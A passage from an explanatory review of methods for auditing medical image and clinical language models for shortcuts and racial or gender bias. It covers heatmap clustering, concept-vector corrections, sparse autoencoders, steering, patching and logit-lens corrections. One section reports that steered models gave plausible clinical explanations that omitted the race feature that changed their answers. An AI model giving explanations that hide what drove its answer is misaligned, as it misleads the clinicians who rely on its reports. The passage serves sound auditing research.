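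**Finding unusual patterns.** In a ResNet50 trained on the skin images, clustering the heatmaps of melanomas revealed the black circle, which is always in the same place. The images with rulers were scattered across the plot and formed a group only when the team clustered the relevance of internal channels. Grouping the channels themselves, by how similarly the network uses them, revealed rulers and a bluish tint. In the X-rays, clustering internal relevance clearly separated the brightened images, so the method can detect a cue that covers every pixel.

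Because the team knew what it had planted, this is an easier test than the one Adebayo and colleagues set in 2022. But the clusters also contained things nobody had planted, including a second kind of black circle and a group of benign moles that the network recognised partly by reddened skin.

A very common artefact may not look like an outlier. Half of the ECGs from patients with a thickened ventricle had the planted signal, so these ECGs formed a main group. The team found the signal with a method that describes each class by several typical patterns, one of which covered exactly that half. An auditor should therefore inspect the large groups as well as the small ones.

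**Representing the cue and finding more examples.** The auditor trains a concept vector on the first examples and uses it to score and rank the remaining images. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and then the auditor retrains the vector. In a network called VGG16, the ranking for pacemakers had an AUROC of 0.70 with the fourth convolutional layer and 0.98 with the tenth, so the auditor has to try several layers. Single neurons usually did worse than vectors. The highest-ranked images without an artefact label included rulers and pacemakers that the original annotators had missed.

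**Locating the artefact.** LRP can also trace the concept score s(x) back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of the cue instead of the diagnosis. With the best layer of ResNet50, 74% of the relevance fell inside the timestamp. For the black circle, the map and the true area never overlapped by more than 16% of their combined area, because the networks responded only to the circle's border. A mask made from this map would leave most of the circle uncovered.

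The team compared several ways to correct the network. One trains it further with a penalty on gradients inside the artefact's mask, which works only if the artefact has a specific location in the image. RR-ClArC instead penalises changes in the output along the concept vector by adding (∇ₐz · h)² to the loss. P-ClArC needs no training and subtracts the artefact's direction from the activations each time the network runs. A reactive version does this only when an image seems to contain the artefact.

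The team tested again, measuring accuracy on clean images and on images from every class with the artefact added. The table gives both figures for ResNet50, clean images first.

| Correction | Skin, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | X-rays, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 28% | 97% → 62% | 81% → 44% |
| Gradient penalty with true masks | 84% → 51% | 97% → 82% | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% → 76% | 97% → 96% | 82% → 79% |
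| P-ClArC | 82% → 59% | 83% → 92% | 72% → 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% → 60% | 97% → 92% | 81% → 76% |

Before correction, the network labeled 2% of the clean images without melanoma as melanoma, and 85% when the circle was added. RR-ClArC repaired most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean digestive-tract images from 97% to 83%, probably because the direction it removed also contained useful information.

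The results were much weaker for vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. With RR-ClArC, accuracy rose only from 27% to 31% on skin images with the circle and stayed at 42% on those with the timestamp. Yet the measured sensitivity to the concept vector fell to zero in both cases, so the artefact's effect probably reached the output along other directions. The mismatch was reversed for ECGs, where P-ClArC cut false diagnoses of a thickened ventricle from 43% to 2% when the planted signal was present, but the TCAV score moved slightly further from 0.5. An auditor can't rely on an internal sensitivity score to confirm a correction, and has to test the network's predictions on altered images.

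These accuracy figures cover only planted artefacts, which the researchers could add to any image. Pahde and colleagues did not measure how far the corrections reduce errors from real rulers or pacemakers. An artefact that overlaps with or resembles the disease would be harder to remove without harming sound predictions.

### Comparing a network with one that predicts sex

An auditor may suspect that a model relies on an attribute such as sex without knowing what that attribute looks like in the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this case, called OSCAR, which compares heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data to predict the same disease, and one trained to predict the patient's sex. If the audited network uses sex as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble those of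 the sex network more than the disease alone would explain.

OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions and ranks them by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank across the test images, which gives one ranking per network. The main measure is a partial correlation:

ρ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the rankings of the audited network and the sex network, while r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the balanced network. If r₁₂ is 0.5 and both r₁₃ and r₂₃ are 0.7, ρ is only 0.02, because the balanced network explains nearly all of the similarity. With the same r₁₂, ρ is 0.48 if r₁₃ and r₂₃ are both 0.2.

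In one experiment, the audited networks learned to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, from 10,000 CheXpert images. All but 25 of the women in the training data had an effusion, and all but 25 of the men did not. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for another network. It fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. When networks learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with a similar skew, the partial correlation was 0.89.

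A probe recovered sex from the internal features of the skewed ResNet50 with an AUROC of 0.92 and from those of the balanced one with an AUROC of 0.91, so it barely distinguished the two networks. The partial correlation distinguished them much better.

OSCAR requires aligned images, a recorded attribute and enough patients for a balanced training set. The balanced network may also rely partly on sex, which would hide some of the shortcut. A high correlation shows only that two networks use the same regions, possibly for different reasons. For example, fluid tends to collect at the base of the lungs, where breast tissue also casts a shadow. The published significance tests treat the regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring cells of a Grad-CAM map often have nearly the same values, so the p-values are probably too small. The fall in correlation as the data became more balanced is better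 evidence than the p-values.

In the X-rays, the regions that contributed to the correlation were spread over much of the image. When Achara and colleagues used these regions to weaken the shortcut, accuracy in the worst-served group rose only from 26% to 30% in ResNet50 and fell slightly in the other network. In photographs of faces, where the cue was more localised, the same procedure raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%. It is therefore easier to find that a network uses a diffuse cue than to remove the cue region by region.

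### Several shortcuts in one collection

A single map averaged over the whole dataset can also hide a cue that affects only some patients. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image. This gives each image two maps, one showing the regions that support agreement with the sex network and one showing the regions that support agreement with the balanced network. An algorithm then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, and an image can match several of them.

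In the CheXpert images, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and areas below the lungs, while the disease maps highlighted the lungs themselves. This pattern is more specific than OSCAR's diffuse result. But the newer study mainly used LRP instead of Grad-CAM, so grouping the images may not fully explain the difference.

A reviewer can use the groups to find likely errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half. They then counted how many of the errors were in the top 20% of the ranked images. A random 20% of the images would contain 20% of the errors on average.

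| Data and suspected attribute | Vision transformer | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57% | 40% |
| Lymph-node tissue, medical centre | 43% | 46% |
| Skin lesions, source collection | 40% | 32% |

For the vision transformer on chest X-rays, which was about 80% accurate, a reviewer who checked the 100 selected images out of 500 would find about 58 of the 101 errors. The error rate among the remaining images would be 11%. The test sets contained equal numbers of patients who did and didn't fit the shortcut, so the number of errors found would differ in ordinary hospital data. When the team retrained the networks, only 26% to 53% of the selected images were the same.

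Maps are also of limited use for the tissue images. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, which changes colour and texture throughout the image. When the researchers covered the regions with the largest shortcut contributions, the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew by 8 to 10 percentage points. Achara and colleagues note that staining, scanner properties and texture may be difficult to isolate by location. Using the patterns, the researchers still found more than 40% of the errors in these images, so the patterns can help reviewers select cases even when they don't reveal the cue.

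### Heatmaps at the bedside

Some products show clinicians heatmaps so they can reject a prediction that rests on the wrong evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

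Each participant diagnosed two patients without help and six with an AI prediction, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The biased models favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and COPD when the X-ray was blurred. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction. For the biased models, the heatmaps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive participant had a chance to notice the bias.

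Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Prediction | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible, but even the upper limit would leave a clear loss. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, and the participants were not radiologists, so specialists trained in these faults might do better. The participants also worked through written cases rather than caring for patients.

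A hospital should therefore not count on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model. A clinician who sees one patient's map has little basis for telling an unusual case from a faulty network. A developer can compare thousands of maps, look for the same cue in other images and change the network before anyone uses it, but few seem to do so. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

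## Looking inside clinical language models

Methods similar to the concept vectors that helped find rulers and pacemakers in medical images also exist for language models. SHAP values and attention weights connect a prediction to words in a note. But a language model can also infer something the note doesn't state, such as the patient's race, and use it in the answer. To check for this, an auditor has to examine the numbers the model calculates between reading the note and writing the answer.

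### Activations and layers

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the existing list, which researchers call the residual stream.

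Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, write the output of an MLP block for an input x as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + aₙ(x)vₙ

Here aⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, which depends on the text, and vⱼ is the fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final token by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" is the log-odds of "Yes", so an auditor can read the output on the same scale as the Mayo score.

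### What each tool can show

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain some piece of information, but not whether the model uses it. Suppose a model has just two activations, u and v. The first is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and the log-odds of "Yes" are 2v. A probe can identify Black patients from u without error, but setting u to 0 changes no answers. If the log-odds were 2v + 0.5u, the probe would be exactly as accurate, but being Black would multiply the odds of "Yes" by 1.6.

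A sparse autoencoder (SAE) suggests how a model represents the information. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies to medical text retrieval, a network represents more features than it has activations by storing them as overlapping directions. One activation then responds to several unrelated things. An SAE approximates the whole list of activations h as

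h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a direction, each zᵢ is the strength of one latent, and b is a constant. Training makes this copy as accurate as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines why a medical model's answers change when someone rewords the question. In that study, an SAE with about 16,000 latents used about 77 for each token and reproduced all but 0.54% of the variance in the activations. After training, researchers name each latent after the text that activates it most strongly.

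The names given to latents are interpretations, and the dictionary of latents can be incomplete. According to *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical images, reports and laboratory data, standard SAEs tend to split concepts into narrow features and neglect broader ones. For instance, an auditor might find latents for several kinds of stroke but none for stroke in general.

To show that a feature affects the output, the auditor has to change the feature and run the model again. Ablation sets the feature to zero or a neutral value. Patching copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, which strengthens or weakens whatever the direction represents. However, a strong intervention can produce activations that no patient's note would.

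### Latents for groups of diseases

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used all of these steps to look for disease concepts in 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion weights. They took 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a later version of MIMIC-III, and used the main billing code to sort them into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They ignored secondary codes because hospitals often copy those from earlier visits.

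In the Qwen models, the best single latent separated one group from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 on held-out patients. A probe that used every activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. To check what the latents responded to, the team tested the ten best for each group. On average, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active for a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" in the Qwen models, and almost none were active for sentences about sport or food. The latents therefore seem to respond more to a clinical story than to the name of a disease.

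Steering along these directions produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the Qwen models. The gain is small, but it is evidence that the directions affect the answers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also cite research in which SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting concepts and worse than plain instructions at changing behaviour, but in their own tests the SAE direction had a stronger effect than the difference between average activations. SAEs also work on medical images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of an image model's performance with only ten features.

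None of this shows whether a model has learned something it shouldn't. Researchers can use billing codes to label a latent for heart disease, but the codes can't show whether a latent combines a disease with traits of the patients who usually receive that diagnosis.

### A latent that links race with cocaine and prison

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for such a mixture in the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2. They passed MIMIC-III discharge summaries of Black and white patients through each model and recorded the highest value of each latent in a middle layer for each note. They then trained a probe with a lasso penalty to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe couldn't rely on explicit mentions alone.

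The latent with the largest weight in each model responded to the term "African-American". On its own, it predicted the patient's race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to high blood pressure in pregnancy and preterm labour, which are more common among Black patients. But some of its strongest activations were on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds, prison and a fight with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

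Ahsan and Wallace reached this result by reading clinical notes. The published names of the latents came from general text and were often misleading. One that fired on heart-valve replacements was named "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and another, supposedly about highway development, responded to blood vessels and dialysis. They therefore had a larger language model write new descriptions from examples of clinical text that did and didn't activate each latent. An auditor who searches a public list for suspicious names could miss a harmful latent or waste time on a harmless one.

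A latent's strongest examples can show an association, but not how often the latent responds to mentions of cocaine or what the model does with it. Ahsan and Wallace used steering to investigate both questions.

### Steering towards "Black"

They asked both models whether the patient in a hospital note was at risk of becoming belligerent, using 500 notes. They then repeated the question with the race latent strengthened by

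α × the highest value of any latent for that text

They chose α using 100 other notes, looking for a value that produced more "Yes" answers without making the text incoherent. They settled on 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one.

| Model | Change in share of "Yes" after steering towards Black | Change after steering towards white |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | +0.51 | −0.01 |
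| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | +0.80 | +0.09 |

A change of 0.51 means that 51 more of every 100 notes received the answer "Yes", although the notes were the same. The models also had to state the patient's race. After steering towards Black, the smaller model gave the patient's race as Black in all of its answers, and the larger model did so in 78%.

The comparison with white patients is imperfect. Ahsan and Wallace found no latent in the middle layers that responded only to white people, because the candidates also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell". They used latents from later layers instead, and in the larger model they needed an α of 0.9. They also favoured values of α that produced many "Yes" answers, so the size of the increase partly reflects that choice.

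Another difficulty is that the latent responds to prison and gunshot wounds as well as to race, so strengthening it may also add some of their meaning. The result shows that the model stores these ideas together and that the combination changes its answers, but replacing "white" with "Black" in a real note might not have an effect of this size.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Ahsan and Wallace also asked the models to explain their answers and searched the explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial". They found none, even though steering had changed the answers. In one example, the smaller model first answered "No" because the note gave no sign of risk. After steering, it answered "Yes" and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor reading only the second explanation would see plausible clinical reasons and no mention of race.

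Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it leaves out something that changed the answer. The explanation here contained no warning, whereas some of Claude's written reasoning in the missing-image study included a warning that was absent from the diagnosis field.

The test has limits. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not have led to the answer. Steering also inserted the racial information directly into the activations, so the note contained no phrase about race to cite. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned before answering and still left out features that drove the answer. An auditor can use a written explanation to get ideas about what to test, but an explanation that doesn't mention race isn't evidence that race had no effect.

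### Ablation works on invented patients

Removing, or ablating, a latent that carries an unwanted association might repair the model. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented a short description of a patient with a given condition. They generated 500 descriptions for each condition and counted how many featured a Black patient. They compared ablating the race latent with instructing the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

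| Condition | Model | Original share | With instruction | With ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Each time, ablation lowered the share more than the instruction did. But in this task the model must write the patient's race, and the latent responds to the term "African-American". Ablating the latent could make the model write that term less often without changing how it judges a patient whose race is already in the notes.

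The second set of tasks was closer to clinical use. The models read real hospital notes and judged whether a patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions, or read written cases and decided whether to offer pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace made two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient. They measured the racial gap as the log-odds of "Yes" for the Black patient minus those for the white patient. They then ablated seven race-related latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

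| Task | Model | Racial gap in log-odds | Change in log-odds of "Yes" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2 billion | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9 billion | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2 billion | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9 billion | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The largest, 0.51, would raise a 50% probability of fibroids to 62%. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

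The figures in the last column are relative changes in the log-odds, so 2.9% doesn't mean that 2.9% of the answers changed. A good correction would remove the racial gap and leave everything else alone, so the overall change could be small even if ablation had worked. The gap is the better measure, and ablation reduced it by only 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and didn't change it in the other three tests. Ablating the latents in five layers at once was no better.

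A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did more, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients. For a hospital that uses one of these models, the instruction is easier to use than ablation and probably more effective, but the hospital would still need to check the result for each task.

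### Why removing the race latents did so little

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few places when the task is simple, but spread it among clinical concepts when the task involves assessing a detailed note. Suppose race adds 0.5 to the log-odds through one race latent and nine clinical latents, each contributing 0.05. Removing the race latent still leaves an effect of 0.45 out of the original 0.5. Similarly, deleting one of three duplicate columns leaves a shortcut in a risk score.

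Deleting the clinical latents as well would remove more of the effect, but the model may need them to recognise disease. Ahsan and Wallace also point out that if auditors have to work out whether each clinical latent is a proxy for race, the SAE no longer makes the model easy to understand. Their account fits the results, but they didn't test it directly. The SAE may also have missed part of the racial information, which would leave the same gap.

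Other studies support the idea that race is spread out. Ahsan had earlier worked with another team on *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which used patching to find where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, stores gender and race. When this model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. The team ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, copied the MLP activations for the word "Male", and pasted them over those for the name of the disease in the original prompt. They scored each location as

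(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the word "Male" before patching and p* is the probability afterwards. If patching raised it from 6% to 53%, the score would be 0.5.

The model represented gender mainly in its middle layers. Patching layer 18 alone made every invented patient male when the team at least doubled the copied activations. Without that amplification, patching did little. Activations for "prostate" in "prostate cancer" worked as well as those for "Male". They also changed the pronoun from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 non-medical sentences, such as "The nurse was fired because".

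Race was harder to change than gender. It affected the results in an early layer and several middle ones, and patching a single layer had a weaker effect. Patching neighbouring layers together worked better.

The same team used patching to assign a gender or race to 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety. For the gender test, they first replaced words such as "she" with neutral ones. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for white ones. The racial difference varied widely between four wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. When the team stated the race in the prompt instead of patching, the difference was 4.3 points. Patching at double strength may exaggerate the effect, so an auditor who wants to know its size in practice should also measure it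 by changing the text.

Hu and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models. They trained probes on sentences from MIMIC-III that stated a patient's race or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. They then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was linked to "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

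When the models had to guess race from hints, Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing its neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of the errors tested. Reversing its neurons for indirect Asian cues helped less, even though those neurons were consistently active. A highly active neuron is therefore not necessarily influential. Hu and colleagues studied guesses about race and didn't test whether the same neurons affect diagnoses.

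Outside medicine, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. When they steered one model's activations towards those for Black-associated names, it rejected almost all the applicants with white-associated names whom it had otherwise approved. Yet SAEs revealed no race-related features in the same model.

### Following a diagnosis through the model

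Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between a symptom and an answer, which ablating one latent does not reveal. It replaces the MLP blocks with a simpler model built from sparse features and draws a graph of how those features influence one another for a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares such graphs with written reasoning. It defines the weight of each link as the earlier feature's activation multiplied by that feature's linear effect on the later one.

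*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the best-known medical example, from research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model read about a patient with signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. When prompted for the next question, it suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph linked the symptoms to that answer through features for preeclampsia, not directly from the words of the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

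For an audit, a graph like this could show whether the model based a diagnosis on the symptoms or on the patient's race. But it describes only one prompt, and the simpler model only approximates the original. People also usually have to group the features by hand, which takes a lot of work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. On questions about capital cities that required a known intermediate step, it found a group for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. The right step is obvious in those questions, but a clinical note contains many possible steps, and nobody knows in advance which ones the model uses.

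### The logit lens

The logit lens is a much cheaper way to follow an answer through the layers. The model normally converts activations into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations of every layer, as if the model had stopped there. For a question with the answers "Yes" and "No", the margin at layer ℓ is

m(ℓ) = logit of "Yes" at layer ℓ − logit of "No" at layer ℓ

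A positive margin favours "Yes". The early values are often unreliable, because the final conversion wasn't designed for early layers.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, used these margins to correct predictions. In their main test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had one of 16 diseases. They ran every question twice, once with a line saying the patient was male and once with a line saying female. They chose diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the answer, so if the two answers differed, at least one was wrong.

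The method, TGS, compares the margin at the final layer with the margin at the earlier layer where the model first clearly separates the two answers, then applies one of three rules. The examples below use the published settings and assume that the margin in the answer equals the margin at the final layer.

| Shape | Early and late margins | Correction | Example: early, late, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
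| Growing conviction | Same sign, and the size grows by more than 0.5 | Push towards the early answer | 1.0, 3.0, 4.0 |
| Static conviction | Same sign, with less growth | Push against the early answer if it is "Yes" | 1.0, 0.8, −0.2 |
| Internal conflict | Opposite signs | None | −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

When the early answer is "No" and the margin hardly grows, TGS also makes no correction. The method only adds to the logit of one answer and subtracts from the logit of the other, so despite its name, it doesn't steer the activations.

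The rule for growing conviction strengthens an answer that is already ahead, which makes sense because Sakib and colleagues found that in most errors of this kind, the margins favoured the correct answer but the model wrote something else. The prompt also allowed "Questionable", which the margin does not include, and this may explain some of these cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a related finding from *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), which traced failures to judge how urgent patients' problems were to the format of the output.

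### What TGS corrects and what it leaves

TGS fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers. Even 1.3% offsets much of the gain, because correct answers were far more common than errors. The published rates imply roughly 2,200 errors among 17,000 answers. TGS would then have fixed about 400 errors and broken about 200 correct answers, raising accuracy from about 87% to 88%.

The other methods did worse. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. Two instructions to rely on clinical findings or be objective also spoiled more answers than they corrected. These results don't contradict Ahsan and Wallace's, because their more successful instruction mentioned race explicitly and they measured the racial gap instead of accuracy.

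The results also varied by disease.

| Disease | Answers that change with the gender word | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5% → 38.0% | 27.3% | 0.7% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% → 21.5% | 39.3% | 0.2% |
| Depression | 29.6% → 27.8% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| High triglycerides | 24.4% → 27.8% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% → 33.8% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| All 16 diseases | 25.1% → 21.5% | 17.7% | 1.3% |

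Even after correction, more than a third of the hypertension answers depended on a word that should have made no difference. TGS made the model less consistent for high triglycerides and venous insufficiency, and for five of the 16 diseases it broke more answers than it fixed. The test is also somewhat artificial, because the researchers added a line without changing the notes, so in one of the two runs that line could contradict the gender in the note.

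TGS fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word changed, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with either word. It is therefore a poor remedy for errors with other causes, such as a disease the model consistently fails to recognise. TGS works without identifying the feature behind an error, so it is useful when nobody knows what the model is relying on, but the auditor learns nothing about the fault in the training data.

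TGS also pushed 47% of the answers further in the direction they already leaned early on. In the first example in the table of shapes, the probability of "Yes" rises from 95% to 98%. Sakib and colleagues report that correct and incorrect answers of this shape have nearly identical margins, so some errors that TGS doesn't correct will become more confident. They measured how many answers changed but not whether the probabilities were calibrated.

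The method also worked on Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, where it made only 0.2% of correct answers wrong. But it needs new settings for some models and tasks. On a task about drug use, the correction did more harm than good at the strength used for the 16 diseases, but helped overall at twice that strength. All three models have 7 to 8 billion weights, and Sakib and colleagues haven't tested larger ones.

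### Which models an auditor can examine

Probes, SAEs, ablation, patching, steering and the logit lens all require access to a model's activations, so the auditor needs open weights or the developer's cooperation. Ahsan and colleagues wanted to explain a bias that others had found in GPT-4, but they couldn't patch GPT-4 and had to use OLMo instead. Outsiders also can't use these methods on the commercial models that invented diagnoses in the missing-image study. TGS needs activations too, although its correction changes only the logits.

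An SAE also has to match the model. Public SAEs exist for the Gemma and Qwen families, and an auditor with enough computing power can train one for another open model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained one for a medical version of Qwen. The disease directions from the new SAE were similar to those from the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835, where 1 means identical.

Studying an open model in place of a hospital's closed one is risky, because even similar models can make different errors. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Llama and Qwen mostly misclassified white patients as Asian, while Mistral mostly misclassified them as Black, although the three models are similar in size. In the study by Ahsan and Wallace, two versions of the same model had opposite racial gaps for pain medication. An auditor can use an open model to decide what to look for, but has to confirm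 any finding on the hospital's model by changing the input text and comparing the answers.

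## Testing whether a suspected feature drives the errors

Weights, attributions, heatmaps and latents can all lead an auditor to suspect a feature, such as a chest drain or a patient's race. The auditor then has to determine whether the model encodes the feature (it can be recovered from the internal activations), whether the model uses it (predictions depend on it), and whether that use is wrong.

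### Encoded, used and wrongly used

A model can encode a feature but hardly use it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied six image networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Four had been trained on everyday photographs, one on biomedical images and one on other chest X-rays. Probes recovered a patient's sex from the networks' activations with an AUROC of 0.94. When the team subtracted the part of the activations that sex could predict and retrained the disease classifiers, their average AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.77), but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among 24 attributes.

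A network can encode race without any medical training. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) took a network trained only on everyday photographs and fitted a new last layer to predict race from chest X-rays. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, about the same as a network trained to detect disease. Glocker and colleagues compare such a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Failing to find race information would rule out that the model uses it, but finding it is only weak evidence that the model does.

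Age is a legitimate feature for a model to use. Removing it lowered the AUROC of the networks in Kim's study by 0.012, because older patients more often have enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs. But a model can overweight a legitimate feature. Sex, for example, is a legitimate risk factor for breast cancer. Suppose the odds of the disease are 100 times lower in men. The correct weight for being male is then −4.6 on the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of 1/100. If the training data contain no men with breast cancer, the weight can fall far below −4.6, and the model may miss an obvious tumour in a man.

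Chest drains are a clearer case of wrong use, since patients who still need a diagnosis of pneumothorax don't have one yet.

Four kinds of test help answer the second and third questions. Comparing matched patients gives the weakest evidence, and testing the model on data where the feature no longer predicts the disease gives the strongest.

### Comparing matched patients

The auditor compares error rates with and without the feature among patients who have the same condition at the same severity. Without this matching, a chest drain might seem to help a network detect a pneumothorax only because doctors insert drains for larger ones, which are easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports how CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, performed on cases grouped by pneumothorax size. CheXNet did poorly at every size without a drain and notably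 better with one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Matching can also show that a gap in errors between groups comes mostly from the makeup of the test set. Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a network had wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients who did have a finding, compared with 19% of white patients. After resampling, the figures were 21% and 20%. But in CheXpert, the network still detected a smaller share of pleural effusions in Black patients after resampling (72%, compared with 78% in white patients), so differences in age and disease rates can't explain that gap.

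Matched patients can still differ in ways the matching didn't cover. *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024) warns that splitting data by one attribute can unbalance others, such as the imaging device. Patients with drains may also be sicker or have their X-rays taken in bed.

### Changing only the feature

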